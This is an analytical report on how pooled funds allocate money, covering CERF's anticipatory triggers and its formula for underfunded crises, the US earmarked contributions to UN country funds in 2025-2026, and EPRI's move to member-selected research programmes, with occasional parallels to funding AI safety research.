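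Automatic payments make it harder to plan the reserve. Suppose a fund has ten plans, each with a one-in-four chance of being activated in a given year and each paying out $4 million if it is. The fund would pay out $10 million a year on average, but if the hazards are independent, there is about an 8% chance that five or more plans activate and the fund needs at least $20 million. The risk is higher if one weather pattern affects several countries at once. CERF estimates this risk by simulating many possible years, and plans its cash so that it can also respond to a large new crisis needing more than $30 million.

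A fund for AI incidents would have trouble copying this method. Weather services measure wind speed independently, but the data on a failed AI system may be available only to its developer. A developer that expected an investigation could delay the payment by withholding the data needed to confirm that the incident had crossed the threshold.

### Choosing among neglected crises

CERF normally reserves about a third of its money for underfunded emergencies, usually in two rounds a year. The coordinator first decides how much to spend in each round. Almost every aid operation is short of money to some degree, so CERF's staff then look for countries with both severe needs and low funding. They measure the funding gap using OCHA's database of humanitarian payments, including money that UN pooled funds have paid or plan to pay.

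They measure severity using the CERF Index for Risk and Vulnerability, which gives every country a score from 0 to 100. It combines three components. R is a general index of the risk of a humanitarian crisis, which covers hazards, vulnerability and the country's capacity to cope. S measures how severe its current crises are. W is CERF's own mix of early warnings, food insecurity and conflict, with equal weight on each. If all three components use the same 0 to 100 scale, the score is:

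(R + S + W) / 3

If a country has no entry in the severity index, CERF averages the other two components. For example, a hypothetical country that scores 60 for risk, 90 for severity and 60 for warnings gets 70 overall. Without the severity entry it would get 60, so missing data can make a severe crisis look milder. Conflict affects the score more than the formula suggests, because it appears in both the general risk index and CERF's own component, where CERF added it to give it more weight.

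The staff plot these scores against funding levels, read the countries' aid plans and consult the UN agencies. According to the methodology note for the second round of 2025 (CERF, 2025), they also consult NGO representatives and the Red Cross and Red Crescent emergency fund. They then sort the countries into ranked groups and recommend a mix of large and small crises. CERF doesn't usually fund the same country in two consecutive rounds, so a country in great need may miss a round because it received money in the previous one.

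A standard formula suggests how much each country should get. It takes account of how much money the country's aid operation needs and how short of that it is, and gives every country a meaningful minimum. CERF names these factors in its paper but doesn't give the equation. A simple equation that fits the description is:

Aᵢ = b + k(Nᵢ − Fᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the grant to country i, b is the minimum grant, Nᵢ is the money the country's operation needs, and Fᵢ is the money the operation has received. The fund sets k so that the grants add up to the budget.

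Suppose two countries share $30 million with a minimum of $4 million each. Country X needs $2 billion and has $800 million, while country Y needs $100 million and has $20 million. X gets $24.6 million and Y gets $5.4 million. Without the minimum, Y would get only $1.9 million, too little for a substantial programme.

The staff adjust the formula's amounts by hand for local circumstances. The coordinator can then change the countries and the amounts because of new information or for "other strategic considerations". CERF then publishes a note explaining the decision.

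When CERF is short of money, funding for neglected crises is more exposed to cuts than funding for new ones. CERF adjusts its spending during the year mainly by changing the size of the second underfunded round. If income is low or new emergencies are expensive, the coordinator can shrink this round, potentially by tens of millions of dollars. Rapid response grants can also shrink, but only towards the lower end of their normal range. The usual one-third share for underfunded emergencies is not a fixed limit, however. In 2025 CERF spent $212 million on them, more than half of its projected income.

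### Where agencies can influence the result

Only UN agencies can receive CERF money directly, although they may pass some of it to NGOs, according to InterAction's *UN Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms* (2026). Eight UN bodies sit on the working group that CERF consults several times during each underfunded round. Each says which emergencies it considers most important and why. OCHA, one of the eight, runs the fund, and the other seven can receive grants from it. The World Food Programme, for example, knows a great deal about hunger but also gains when CERF chooses a hunger crisis.

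Agencies can also influence the formula's result through their estimates of need. In the example above, if agencies in country Y raised their estimate from $100 million to $200 million while funding stayed at $20 million, Y's grant would rise from $5.4 million to $6.9 million at X's expense. The higher estimate may be more accurate, but the formula gives the same result if it is inflated. CERF's independent measures of severity help because they use published data on hunger and conflict, which a single agency would find hard to manipulate.

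Once CERF has selected a country, a UN official there decides how to divide the money among agencies and sectors. CERF expects this official to act as a neutral broker and focus agencies on collective results rather than their own funding goals. It also advises officials to agree on a strategy before anyone discusses shares of the budget. CERF's *Guidance* (2025) tells officials that the money should go where it will have the greatest effect, which need not be the most underfunded sectors. Officials can therefore pass over an agency that merely has the largest funding gap, but outsiders will find it harder to check which use has the "greatest effect" than to check a funding shortfall.

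Under the same guidance, officials should favour programmes in which UN agencies have an advantage over other organisations. This is sensible if only UN agencies can receive the money, but work better suited to a local charity may get less attention as a result. CERF therefore asks agencies to pass more of their grants to local groups and consult those groups on priorities.

CERF normally chooses which countries receive its money, but in March and April 2020 it paid $95 million for the Covid response to agencies' headquarters and let them choose the countries within certain limits. CERF defended this as quicker than running its own global analysis. It also meant that the agencies' own priorities could affect which countries got help.

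### Keeping themes out of the choice of countries

The coordinator sometimes wants to promote a cause such as disability inclusion or protection from violence against women. This could easily distort the round if CERF chose countries with good projects on that theme over the most neglected countries. To prevent this, CERF ignores the theme when selecting countries and usually funds it with a separate sum added to the ordinary grants. It also limits that sum to a small part of the round. In 2021, it added $10 million for people with disabilities to a round totalling $135 million. Experts helped choose seven of the recipient countries to receive the extra money.

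The separation protects the choice of countries better than the choice of spending within them. CERF reports that one envelope of $5.5 million for work on gender-based violence led to almost $22 million being spent on that and related work in ten countries. If some of that came from the countries' ordinary grants, the envelope drew other money towards its theme, much as Waddington described for earmarked health aid. This may have been an improvement, since the work could have been badly neglected, but the envelope would have shifted priorities more than its size suggests.

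### The round of October 2026

On 2 October 2026 Fletcher released $160 million for 12 underfunded crises. OCHA's announcement, published by allAfrica as allAfrica's *UN Releases $160 Million to Save Lives in 12 Underfunded Humanitarian Crises* (2026), gives the following country amounts:

| Recipient | Amount for each |
|---|---|
| Afghanistan, occupied Palestinian territory, Yemen | $18 million |
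| Somalia, Sudan | $16 million |
| South Sudan | $15 million |
| Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger | $10 million |
| Chad | $9 million |
| Cameroon | $6 million |
| Cuba | $4 million |

These total $150 million. The other $10 million is for people with disabilities in the same 12 places, so nothing suggests that the theme brought in a country CERF would otherwise have left out. A separate UN disability fund will contribute up to $4 million more.

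The sums are probably not the raw results of a formula. Three recipients get exactly $18 million and three get exactly $10 million, which suggests that CERF rounded the amounts, grouped similar crises or adjusted the amounts by hand. An outsider would need to compare the formula's figures and the staff's recommendation with the final amounts to measure the effect of that discretion.

At least seven of the twelve had also received money in the 2025 rounds. Afghanistan, Chad, Niger, Somalia and Sudan were in the early round, covered in DevelopmentAid's *UN releases US$110 million to shore up life-saving assistance*, and Burkina Faso and Mali were in the December round. None of the seven countries named in CERF's announcement of the December round had been in the early one, as expected under the rule against consecutive grants.

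The list also shows that a crisis can get heavy news coverage and still count as neglected under CERF's definition. The war in Gaza has had enormous publicity, but aid for the Palestinian territory can still fall far short of what people there need. Honduras is not on the list, although its plan had the lowest funding coverage in 2025. OCHA's announcement does not give reasons for individual countries, but under CERF's method, low funding alone would not qualify Honduras if other countries had more severe needs.

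Five of the twelve countries are among ten places where Fletcher has called for diplomatic action because aid workers cannot reach people, according to Global Issues' *‘Money alone won’t get us there’* (2026). A formula based on need and funding gaps could recommend a large grant where agencies cannot spend it, which is a good reason to let staff adjust the amounts.

The UN hopes to reach 87 million people with the most severe needs in 2026. Divided among them, $160 million would be less than $2 each. CERF can therefore do little to correct the pattern that Rost and Clarke found unless its choices also change what other donors do.

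### Whether other donors follow the fund

Political scientist Lisa Dellmuth tested this in a 2026 study that Dellmuth and Rost summarise. She matched CERF grants and bilateral humanitarian aid, which governments give outside the fund, by recipient country. Other donors' money tended to follow CERF's. This held when she adjusted for humanitarian need, conflict, trade and economic development, and it did not depend on the size of the donor. If CERF's grants led other donors to give more, this is crowding in.

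She also looked at how Sweden makes its decisions. The Swedish aid agency revises its plans several times a year as crises change, so a CERF grant could influence them. When Sweden announced money for the famine response in Somalia in 2017, it mentioned CERF's funding, and the study reports other similar cases. These cases show that Swedish officials knew about CERF's grants, but Sweden might have given the same amount without them.

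Nicolas Rost, who co-wrote both the summary and the study of media coverage, is CERF's head of programme, so he has an interest in showing that donors neglect some crises and that CERF helps to correct this. Dellmuth, of Stockholm University, wrote the crowding-in study alone. The summary also cites reports from country teams, almost all of which say that a CERF grant helps the teams raise money elsewhere. These reports are weaker evidence, because the teams receive the grants and CERF asks them to explain in their applications how they will use the money to attract other donors.

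Shared information could produce the same pattern. CERF and donor governments read many of the same famine projections, conflict reports and disaster assessments. If a projection worsens in March, CERF might pay in April and Sweden in June, both in response to it. CERF is designed to pay first. In Devex's *The fund that functions like the ambulance for the UN*, Lisa Doughten, who oversaw CERF's operations, described it as getting activities started while donors were "getting their act together". We would therefore expect this order of payments even if donors ignored CERF. Adjusting for need helps only as far as the data capture what donors knew at the time, including sudden changes within a year.

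The conditional and automatic payments offer a better test. Two similar storms with winds of 120 and 116 km/h would cause much the same damage, and the available information would be much the same, but under the condition used for Cyclone Chido, CERF would pay only for the first. If other donors consistently gave more after storms just above the threshold than after those just below it, this would be good evidence that the CERF grant influenced them. There have been too few such cases for a reliable comparison. CERF could also compare countries just above and just below the cut-off in its underfunded rounds, if it recorded the ranking before anyone adjusted it.

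Even if a CERF grant leads other donors to give more to one country (crowding in), total aid may not increase. A donor with a fixed budget might respond to a grant for Somalia by giving more to Somalia and less to Ethiopia. That could still improve the distribution of aid if CERF had identified the greater need. A grant also does not reliably attract enough money to end a shortage. Honduras was included in CERF's first underfunded round of 2025 but still finished the year with the worst-funded response plan.

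If donors do follow CERF, its mistakes also misdirect more money. Suppose each dollar from the fund draws another 50 cents away from other crises. If the coordinator sends $10 million to the wrong country, $15 million ends up in the wrong place.

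## The US contribution to UN country funds, 2025 to 2026: one large donor in a common pool

Besides CERF, the UN runs pooled funds for individual countries. Donors choose the country, and UN officials there decide how to spend the money. These country funds received $1.15 billion from all donors in 2024. In December 2025 the United States pledged $2 billion, most of it for the country funds, and in May 2026 it pledged another $1.8 billion. The United States set conditions on how its money could be spent within each country, a decision the ordinary rules leave to the UN.

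### How a country fund normally decides

OCHA manages the country funds as well as CERF. Under OCHA's *Country-based Pooled Funds Global Guidelines* (2022), the humanitarian coordinator, who leads the UN's aid effort in a country, sets the priorities and budget for each allocation and approves every project. An advisory board has up to three representatives each from donors, UN agencies, international NGOs and national NGOs. Donors can give advice through the board but cannot veto decisions.

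The coordinator can allocate money in two ways. In a standard allocation, OCHA publishes a strategy and calls for proposals, and review committees score them against fixed criteria. It takes 35 to 45 working days to reach signed grant agreements, and the first payment can take another ten. In a reserve allocation, which is meant for emergencies, OCHA invites proposals from organisations it has already selected. InterAction, an alliance of American aid organisations, says this money can arrive in 8 to 20 days.

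Most of the funds' money already went through the emergency route before the US award. OIOS's *Audit of the management and oversight of country-based pooled funds* (2025), by the UN's internal auditors, found that reserve allocations made up 58% of the money in 2023 and 56% in 2024. The auditors examined 15 of these allocations. In ten, OCHA had picked a single organisation for each project without competition, and for five of those ten it had not recorded why.

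Under the guidelines, a donor's money is unearmarked once it reaches the country, but some donors attach further conditions. Two large donors required OCHA to spend the interest on their contributions only in the funds they had chosen. OCHA had to track that interest separately and spent these donors' money first so that less interest would build up.

### The terms of the US award

The United States used to fund UN aid through hundreds of separate project grants. Jeremy Lewin, the State Department official responsible for foreign aid, signed the new agreement with Fletcher on 29 December 2025. He said at the signing that officials had been unable to move money out of a grant that had run into trouble, and had needed an entirely new grant when needs shifted to another part of a country (transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *OCHA*, 2025). Under the agreement, a coordinator can move US money among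 organisations. Lynch (2026), in *Inside US-UN plan to remake funding for humanitarian crises*, reported that the big UN agencies would have to compete for it.

The agreement loosened earmarking for the United States but increased it in the country funds, because other donors' contributions came with fewer conditions. Lewin said the US money would sit in a "separate pocket" that required close coordination with Washington. Agreements for each country would let the United States set policy limits and keep the aid focused on American priorities as well as on need. The U.S. Department of State's *More Lives Saved for Fewer Taxpayer Dollars* (2025) also mentions "negative earmarks", which rule out certain uses of the money. Lewin gave climate work as an example of what the new model would cut.

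OCHA then issued guidance requiring coordinators to use a faster version of the reserve allocation and direct the award to people at levels 4 and 5 of the UN's five-level scale of need. Recipients signed a grant agreement written for this award alone and had six months to spend the money. Fletcher approved a global waiver of the financial and risk rules because the ordinary reserve procedure was too slow. Normally a coordinator requests such a waiver for one fund, and OCHA's executive officer decides.

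InterAction listed the expected sums as of 25 February 2026:

| Expected amount for each | Recipient |
|---|---|
| $200 million | Sudan |
| $150 million | Bangladesh, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Syria, Central America (El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras together) |
| $125 million | Haiti and its region, Nigeria, Ukraine |
| $100 million | Chad, Colombia, Ethiopia, Myanmar, South Sudan |
| $75 million | Uganda |
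| $50 million | Kenya, Mozambique, CERF |
| $200 million | Monitoring and other costs |

These amounts add up to $2.1 billion, slightly more than the pledge, so some of them must have been provisional. The countries' share is $1.85 billion. If other donors gave the country funds $1 billion, about what all donors gave in 2025, the United States would supply 65% of the money.

### Which conditions are earmarks

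InterAction says the agreement creates no earmarking authority and that the United States does not direct money to particular countries or projects. The claim about countries seems inconsistent with InterAction's own list of sums. Critics cited in Devex's *State channeling much of aid via UN Office* (2026) called the money tightly earmarked. The published terms fix a country and part of an objective, which counts as "earmarked" on the Grand Bargain's scale, not "tightly earmarked".

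Other conditions don't name a country or purpose but still affect which projects can get money.

| Condition | Effect on the choice of projects | Type |
|---|---|---|
| List of countries | Excludes crises elsewhere | Earmark |
| Banned activities | Leaves work such as climate projects to other donors | Earmark |
| Severity levels 4 and 5 only | Excludes people at level 3, even if early help would stop them getting worse | Earmark |
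| Six months to spend | Favours goods and cash, and organisations that can expand quickly | Acts as an earmark |
| Applications by invitation | Excludes organisations that OCHA has not selected | Acts as an earmark |
| Extra reporting | Favours organisations with large administrative staffs | Acts as an earmark |

The severity condition probably distorts the funds' choices least, since they exist to help people in great need, but the deadline may matter more. Suppose a local charity spends $1 million a year and a UN agency's country office spends $100 million. A six-month grant of $2 million would add four times the charity's normal spending over that period, but only 4% to the agency's. The charity would have to hire staff, rent vehicles and find suppliers, then dismiss most of the new staff when the grant ended. A coordinator who wanted to favour local groups might still choose the agency,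 because money left unspent at the deadline would look like failure.

A deadline also affects what recipients do. In ICVA and InterAction's *OCHA US Reserve Allocation Member Survey* (2026), several organisations reported that the six-month limit had led them to favour handing out goods and cash over providing health care, nutrition and protection. The limit could have this effect without the United States expressing any preference for goods over clinics. The same could happen in a safety research fund if a company required all of its donation to be spent within six months. Teams that already had staff and computing could apply, but a new team would struggle even if its proposal was better.

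### The countries left out

The first list did not include Afghanistan, Yemen or Gaza. Dawn reported that Lewin said Afghanistan and Yemen were left out because of the risk that aid would be diverted to the Taliban and other groups that the United States lists as terrorist organisations. Aid for Gaza would follow a separate track, linked to President Trump's plan for the territory. Lewin said that American and UN interests were broadly aligned in the chosen countries.

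Diversion is a legitimate concern, and a fund applying its own criteria might also give less to a country where armed groups take the aid. But choosing countries by shared interests is different from choosing them by need. Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Uganda, Kenya and Central America together were due to receive $525 million, 28% of the country money, although InterAction lists them as having no UN humanitarian response plan, the document that ordinarily guides a country fund. Where there is no plan, OCHA's guidance allows "other appropriate analysis" of severity.

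The list also included Honduras, which other donors had neglected. It was to share $150 million with El Salvador and Guatemala. The sums alone don't show whether Honduras was on the list because of need or because of American interest in the region.

Other donors could in theory offset the US choice. Suppose they give $90 million to the countries on the list and $60 million to those off it, and this 60:40 split matches need. The United States then adds $180 million to the listed countries, which brings the total to $330 million. A 60:40 split of that total would be $198 million for the listed countries and $132 million for the unlisted ones. To restore that split, the other donors would have to move $72 million to the unlisted countries, or 80% of what they had been giving to the listed ones.

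OCHA cannot move donors' money between countries, because each donor has tied its contribution to a particular country. The donors would have to move it themselves, and a government that has supported Sudan for years may be reluctant to withdraw when the United States starts contributing there. CERF can move its money between countries, but in October 2026 it could give Afghanistan, Yemen and the Palestinian territory only $18 million each.

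It isn't yet clear whether other donors moved money towards the excluded countries. OCHA publishes contributions by donor and fund, so researchers could compare payments to the Afghan and Yemeni funds before and after the agreement. They would need to allow for general cuts in aid. A government that cut its total aid by 30% but its payments to Yemen by only 10% would have given Yemen less money but a larger share of its aid.

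Offsetting is easier within a listed country, where a coordinator can spend ordinary contributions on work that the United States won't pay for, such as help for people at severity level 3. According to UN Geneva's *UN welcomes $1.8 billion US boost for humanitarian operations* (2026), the US money tripled the pooled funding available in the chosen crises. If the whole increase came from the United States, other donors supplied a third of the total, which coordinators could use to offset the US conditions. But six of the 18 crises had started the year with no pooled funding, so their coordinators had no other money to use this way unless more donors joined later.

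The US pledge of May 2026 extended the programme to 21 countries and again included CERF, according to WAM's *US announces additional $1.8 billion support for UN relief programmes* (2026). InterAction welcomed the addition of three "high-priority" countries and asked the UN to keep managing the aid based on need.

### Whether the funds could have refused

The case for accepting the conditions is that the UN might otherwise have received much less. American humanitarian aid fell from about $11 billion in 2024 to $2.7 billion in 2025, according to UN figures in Dawn. JNS's *US pledges $2 billion in UN aid, demands reforms* quotes Fletcher as saying that a month before the pledge he would have expected nothing. *Further Details on US $2 billion contribution to UN Programs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Jeremy Konyndyk, president of the charity Refugees International, called the pledge "better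 than zero" but warned that it would be a catastrophe if no more followed.

If the United States really would have given nothing otherwise, the excluded countries lost nothing directly, because the new money added to other donors' contributions without reducing them. Afghanistan and Yemen did lose money if the United States would otherwise have given $1 billion without these conditions and part of it would have gone to them. Fletcher knew more about the negotiations than outsiders, but he also had a reason to make the deal look good. Lewin said that the $2 billion was not the year's full humanitarian budget.

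OCHA also gains from large contributions. According to OIOS, the UN keeps 3% of what the country funds pay out, and most of that supports OCHA's own work. At the usual rate, $1.85 billion would bring the UN about $55 million. OCHA was cutting staff at the time, so even an impartial official could have found the offer hard to turn down.

Paying in instalments also gave the United States influence beyond the written terms. Lewin called the first $2 billion an "initial anchor commitment" and said the United States would hold Fletcher to account. The advisory boards' rules don't limit this kind of influence, because the decision to renew is made outside the fund.

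### What the reported results measure

The State Department reports that 92% of the money reached the highest-severity needs, that awards took seven days on average to disburse, and that a record 13% went to local partners.

The 92% figure mainly shows that organisations followed the rules, since OCHA had told coordinators to spend the money only at levels 4 and 5. To show better targeting, the State Department would need the corresponding share for ordinary allocations or for its own earlier grants. The figure also doesn't account for the choice of countries. A dollar spent at level 4 in Kenya counts as a success even if it could have helped someone at level 5 in Yemen.

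Seven days would be only a modest improvement if counted from the signing of the agreement, because the ordinary rules for standard allocations allow up to ten working days from then to the first payment. If counted from the start of the process, seven days would be faster than the usual 8 to 20 for a reserve allocation. The total amount under implementation is better evidence of speed. OCHA had reached $1.71 billion by mid-May, and Fletcher said the money had helped 14.4 million people in the first four months of 2026.

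The local share is the most disputed figure. InterAction puts the share of country fund money that went to local and national organisations in 2024 at 46%, compared with the US figure of 13%. Both can be accurate, and 13% can still be a record if the State Department is comparing it with its own earlier grants, which went largely to UN agencies and big NGOs. The country funds, by contrast, have a stated preference for local groups.

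The two percentages also have different bases. The audit shows that the 46% includes sub-grants, which is money that a UN agency or international NGO receives and passes on. Devex's 13% is the share that local organisations in 14 approved countries were due to receive. If it counts only direct grants, it understates their final share. But members told ICVA and InterAction that OCHA had discouraged sub-grants under this award, so including them would probably not close the gap of 33 percentage points. The two figures also cover different countries, and where no pooled fund existed before 2026, few local organisations are likely to have passed OCHA's checks in time.

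Local groups could receive more money even if their share falls. If 13% of the $1.71 billion goes to them, they get about $220 million. In 2024, the funds allocated $938 million, of which local groups received $426 million. If ordinary contributions continue on the same pattern, local groups would have about $650 million in total, about 50% more than in 2024, while their share of all the money would drop from 46% to about 24%. A charity in Sudan could therefore be better off even though the fund as a whole had moved towards large agencies.

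The State Department also claimed that the new model would save American taxpayers nearly $1.9 billion, because each dollar would do about twice as much good. This was a forecast, made on the day of the signing, before anyone had spent the money. Some of the saving could be real, since both sides had hundreds of people administering grants. But Lewin's estimate compares the cost of "the same type of activities" under the old and new systems, and it would be hard to separate lower overheads from a shift towards cheaper kinds of aid.

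### What aid organisations said

In March 2026 InterAction and ICVA, an international network of NGOs, surveyed their members about the first round. They received 104 responses from 72 organisations, covering all 18 crises. Local and national NGOs sent 32, NGO forums sent nine, and international NGOs sent the rest. The table shows six of the nine aspects respondents rated.

| Aspect | Poor or very poor | Satisfactory or better |
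|---|---|---|
| Ability to shape the grant's terms | 74% | 26% |
| Fairness and transparency of decisions | 70% | 30% |
| Ability to shape the allocation | 69% | 31% |
| Time to apply | 64% | 36% |
| Clarity about eligible types of project | 39% | 61% |
| Access to OCHA's leadership | 38% | 62% |

Respondents said that decisions were centralised and sometimes depended on personalities, and that criteria varied from country to country. Many thought that the need to absorb large sums quickly favoured UN agencies and large international NGOs. Some organisations had waived their normal purchasing procedures or dropped spot checks to meet the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the American demand for accountability. Members praised the fast decisions, simpler forms and early payments. Most supported continuing with reserve allocations if OCHA changed the terms.

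This kind of survey can't show how unfair the decisions were. Organisations that had missed out had more reason to answer, and some organisations answered more than once. The survey has no comparable ratings for ordinary allocations, so some of the discontent may predate the US contribution. The auditors found unrecorded selections in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that it does. ICVA and InterAction also represent NGOs, which compete with UN agencies for the same money.

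Several international NGOs reported that they gave up their usual practice of working through local partners. Their complaint is more credible because they may have benefited from the problem they describe. International NGOs submitted about 60% of the responses and received large sums from the award. Devex lists $60.7 million for the Norwegian Refugee Council and $40 million for Save the Children.

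OCHA spokesperson Eri Kaneko defended the design, telling Devex that the money was "explicitly for life saving assistance" and would go to people whose survival depended on a rapid response. In May Fletcher said that the agencies had cut bureaucracy, shortened the allocation process and set up an online system showing where the money went. Neither statement covers how OCHA chose the recipients. In response to the earlier audit, however, OCHA had agreed to monitor more closely how its staff select organisations for reserve allocations.

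The United States extended the time limit to 12 months for the second round, which may help to settle why local groups got so little of the first. Large agencies blamed the six-month limit, according to allAfrica's *Who Should Run Pooled Funds?*, a newsletter on aid policy. Others blamed the eligibility rules: registration that was slow or closed to new applicants, lists of recipients drawn up in advance, and a head start for UN agencies. If the local share rises sharply under the same eligibility rules, the agencies' explanation gains support. If it stays near 13%, the eligibility rules are the more likely cause. The comparison won't be clean, because the list of countries also changed and local groups have had longer to register.

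### Who should control the pool

American conservatives object that the United States has too little control. In July 2026, the Heritage Foundation's *State Department Must Stop Funding Radical U.N. “Humanitarian” Agency* argued that the State Department was ceding control of taxpayers' money to OCHA, and warned that the money could reach organisations the administration had banned, such as the World Health Organization. Aid specialists worry that the United States has too much control. Courtney Blake, who used to manage the American aid agency's relations with OCHA, told Devex that the arrangements "aren't functioning like pooled funds".

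The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The United States has a great deal of control over countries, purposes and deadlines, and OCHA over which organisations receive the money. Lewin said that other donors could join and that some American limits might not apply to them. But if every donor had its own account and limits, the fund would be a set of separate grant programmes with one administrator. It would save paperwork but lose the main benefit of pooling, the coordinator's ability to compare all the needs with all the money.

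Others question whether OCHA should be the administrator. In May 2026 the Lancet Commission on Health, Conflict, and Forced Displacement proposed a global pooled fund that no single body, including the UN, would run. Its chair, Paul Spiegel, told the newsletter that OCHA might have a conflict of interest, because most of the money had gone to UN agencies and international NGOs that belong to the same country teams. The audit only partly supports this. In 2023 and 2024, UN agencies received 14.4% of the country funds' allocations, international NGOs received 43.2%, and national NGOs received nearly all the rest. Spiegel's concern applies more strongly to CERF, which can pay only UN agencies directly.

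A new administrator would have as much reason as OCHA to fear losing a dominant donor. Separating the administrator from the recipients protects against favouritism among agencies, but protecting the funds from a donor's influence requires other measures, such as a cap on any one donor's share or payments committed several years ahead. A cap could force the funds to refuse money while other donors are cutting their aid. If the other donors had given $1 billion and no donor could supply more than half of the total, the funds would have had to turn down $850 million of the US contribution of $1.85 billion.

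OCHA has also been reluctant to declare the American money separate from its pooled funds, according to the newsletter. A clear separation would let OCHA report the local share of its ordinary allocations without the American money lowering the figure. It would also show clearly how small the ordinary funds are in comparison.

### Direct grants since June 2026

The State Department had said it expected all American money for UN humanitarian work to go through OCHA's pooled funds over time, though Lewin allowed for a few exceptions. Two large exceptions soon followed, with grants of more than $800 million to the World Food Programme (WFP) and more than $218 million to UNICEF, according to Global Issues' *US makes $1 billion contribution to UN child rights and food agencies* (2026). WFP called its grant a "direct contribution" for work in at least 37 countries. Together the grants make up about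 a fifth of the $4.8 billion the United States had announced since December.

VOVWORLD, a Vietnamese broadcaster, described the grants to the two agencies as the second and third in a series of awards to "trusted and vetted" organisations that builds on the December agreement. The agencies can still move money among countries and activities within their own mandates, but a coordinator can't move money from the food agency to a local clinic, as the pooled arrangement would allow. The grants reduce the pressure on the largest agencies to compete for pooled money, although that competition was one of the reforms the United States had wanted.

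## The Electric Power Research Institute: from common dues to programmes chosen by members

A pooled fund can also let every donor choose what its money supports, as the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does. American electricity companies founded it in 1972 as a nonprofit for shared research. For two decades they paid into one budget and received all the results. Since 1995 they have chosen which research programmes to buy.

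### Fixed dues and shared results

A blackout in November 1965 left 30 million people without power, and Congress later considered a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity bills. The industry offered to run and fund the research itself. The National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, based on interviews with EPRI managers in 1997, reports that each company originally paid dues under a fixed formula based on its number of customers, generation and revenue. In return, it got all the research results and could put its people on EPRI's committees and board. At its peak, the membership represented about 90% of US generating capacity.

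Members influenced the research collectively. Each year the board and a senior advisory committee set the total budget and divided it among broad areas such as generation, transmission and the environment. Specialist committees and EPRI's staff then proposed projects, which the board and the senior committee generally approved. If an area had too little money for all its proposed projects, the staff ranked them and dropped the lowest. A company could argue against a project, but it could not withhold its share of the cost without leaving EPRI.

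Most companies would have saved little by leaving. GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from the investigative office of Congress, explains that state regulators let utilities recover research spending from their customers. Companies could choose whether to join, but the customers who paid for membership through their bills had no say. Utilities also had local monopolies, so research that helped one rarely harmed another.

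### Competition and the menu

Both conditions weakened in the 1990s, when regulators began opening electricity markets to competition. A company that sells at a market price can't count on passing its research costs to customers. It may also be paying for an improvement that is worth more to a rival. According to the National Academies account, the members had largely lost their common interest, and falling participation forced EPRI to cut its research budget and staff.

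EPRI responded by letting members choose which projects to fund. Its magazine, EPRI Journal (1997), dates this policy, called Progressive Flexibility, to 1995. Staff first estimated a project's likely users, benefits, chance of success and risk of overspending. The advisory committees then reviewed the project and the board approved it in principle, but it went ahead only if enough members bought a share. The price of a share depended on how many members bought one, and EPRI could adjust the price for a member's size. A single company could also pay for a whole project. By 1997 only about 10% of members still supported all or most of the programme.

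Members' choice of programmes also affected governance. EPRI weighted each company's board vote by its participation in the topic concerned, so a company that bought no environmental research had little say over it. EPRI also became more commercial. It planned a taxable subsidiary for its customer-technology research and identified 10 of that group's 46 projects that might move there. The following year, EPRI Journal (1998) described EPRI as a company with products and services for more than 700 organisations.

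Members who did not pay for a project no longer received its results. This reduces free-riding, where companies benefit from research that others funded, but it also keeps results from companies that could use them at almost no extra cost. For some custom projects, EPRI softened the rule by giving the companies that paid exclusive use for three years and then opening the results to other members funding the same area. A fund for AI safety research would have more trouble withholding its results, because an unsafe system at a company that hadn't paid could still harm everyone else.

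### How a worthwhile project can lose its buyers

Dividing a project's cost among its buyers can make a worthwhile project fail. Suppose a project costs $450,000 and ten companies could use it. It is worth $100,000 to the first, $90,000 to the second, and so on down to $10,000 to the tenth. Its total value to them is $550,000, so the project is worth doing.

If all ten buy equal shares, each pays $45,000. The four companies that value the project at $40,000 or less drop out, which raises the price for the remaining six to $75,000 each. Three more then leave, and the last three would have to pay $150,000 each, more than the project is worth to any of them. Nobody buys it, and the group loses a net benefit of $100,000.

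A cheaper project can go ahead with fewer buyers. If the project cost $300,000, six companies would pay $50,000 each, and the sixth would just break even. The other four would go without results worth $100,000 to them in total.

Fixed dues would pay for both projects, but four of the ten companies would lose money on the first one. They would have a reason to stay only if other projects in the budget made up for the loss. That was more likely when the companies were monopolies with similar problems. EPRI has since opened its membership to independent power producers, energy service companies and others. Its chief operating officer, Ric Rudman, told the magazine that a broader membership made it harder to find research that everyone could use.

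### Income and long-term research after 1995

Utilities were cutting research before EPRI let members choose programmes in 1995. GAO (1998) reports that their spending on electricity research fell by about 33% between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million, as they cut costs in expectation of competition. That implies they spent about $710 million in 1993.

Companies also changed the kind of research they supported. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research Support for the Power Industry* reports that electricity and gas companies cut basic research by two thirds between 1995 and 1996, while spending more on development projects. This suggests that competition would have pushed EPRI towards short-term work even under fixed dues. But these totals cover whole industries, so they don't establish how much EPRI would have received under the old rules.

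The menu of programmes may have slowed the loss of members. In early 1997 EPRI reported record participation, which is consistent with the budget cuts if more companies belonged but many paid less. As with earmarks, whether the menu raised EPRI's income depends on how much members would have paid without it.

EPRI's managers recognised that members would neglect long-term and risky projects. The board therefore set aside about 12% of the budget for what it called strategic research. Half of this went to the units that ran the ordinary programmes, and a separate unit managed the other half for more speculative work. If that unit showed an idea to be feasible, an ordinary unit could develop it, but only if members would pay. The reserve could therefore fund the start of a long-term project but did not guarantee the money to finish it. However, EPRI had always favoured applied research, so letting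 members choose programmes was not the original reason it did little basic research.

Rudman said that research consortia were "struggling to find ways of sustaining long-term, strategic work", partly because companies were leaving more decisions to lower levels of management, where people focused on immediate technical problems. His concern is more credible because he had been the chief architect of the menu. EPRI planned to reward broad support from 1997 with discounts, preferred advisory rights and priority for board nominations. Members would qualify if they funded more than 60% of its programme, took part in at least three business groups and had belonged for two years.

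Environmental research had an advantage over other public-interest work because regulation created buyers for it. The National Academies account describes this research as especially market driven, as companies faced stricter environmental requirements. A company that must reduce its emissions will pay to learn how to do it cheaply, but it has less reason to pay for a study that might lead to stricter limits. A large environmental research budget may therefore include little work on harms that regulators have not yet addressed.

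### What members gain from choosing

The argument for letting members choose programmes is that their payments show what they find useful. Under fixed dues, an engineer on a committee could support a project while other companies paid most of the cost. In the 1980s EPRI was concerned that only about 10% of its results in some areas came into widespread use within three to five years. Its managers said requiring users to commit money had largely solved this problem.

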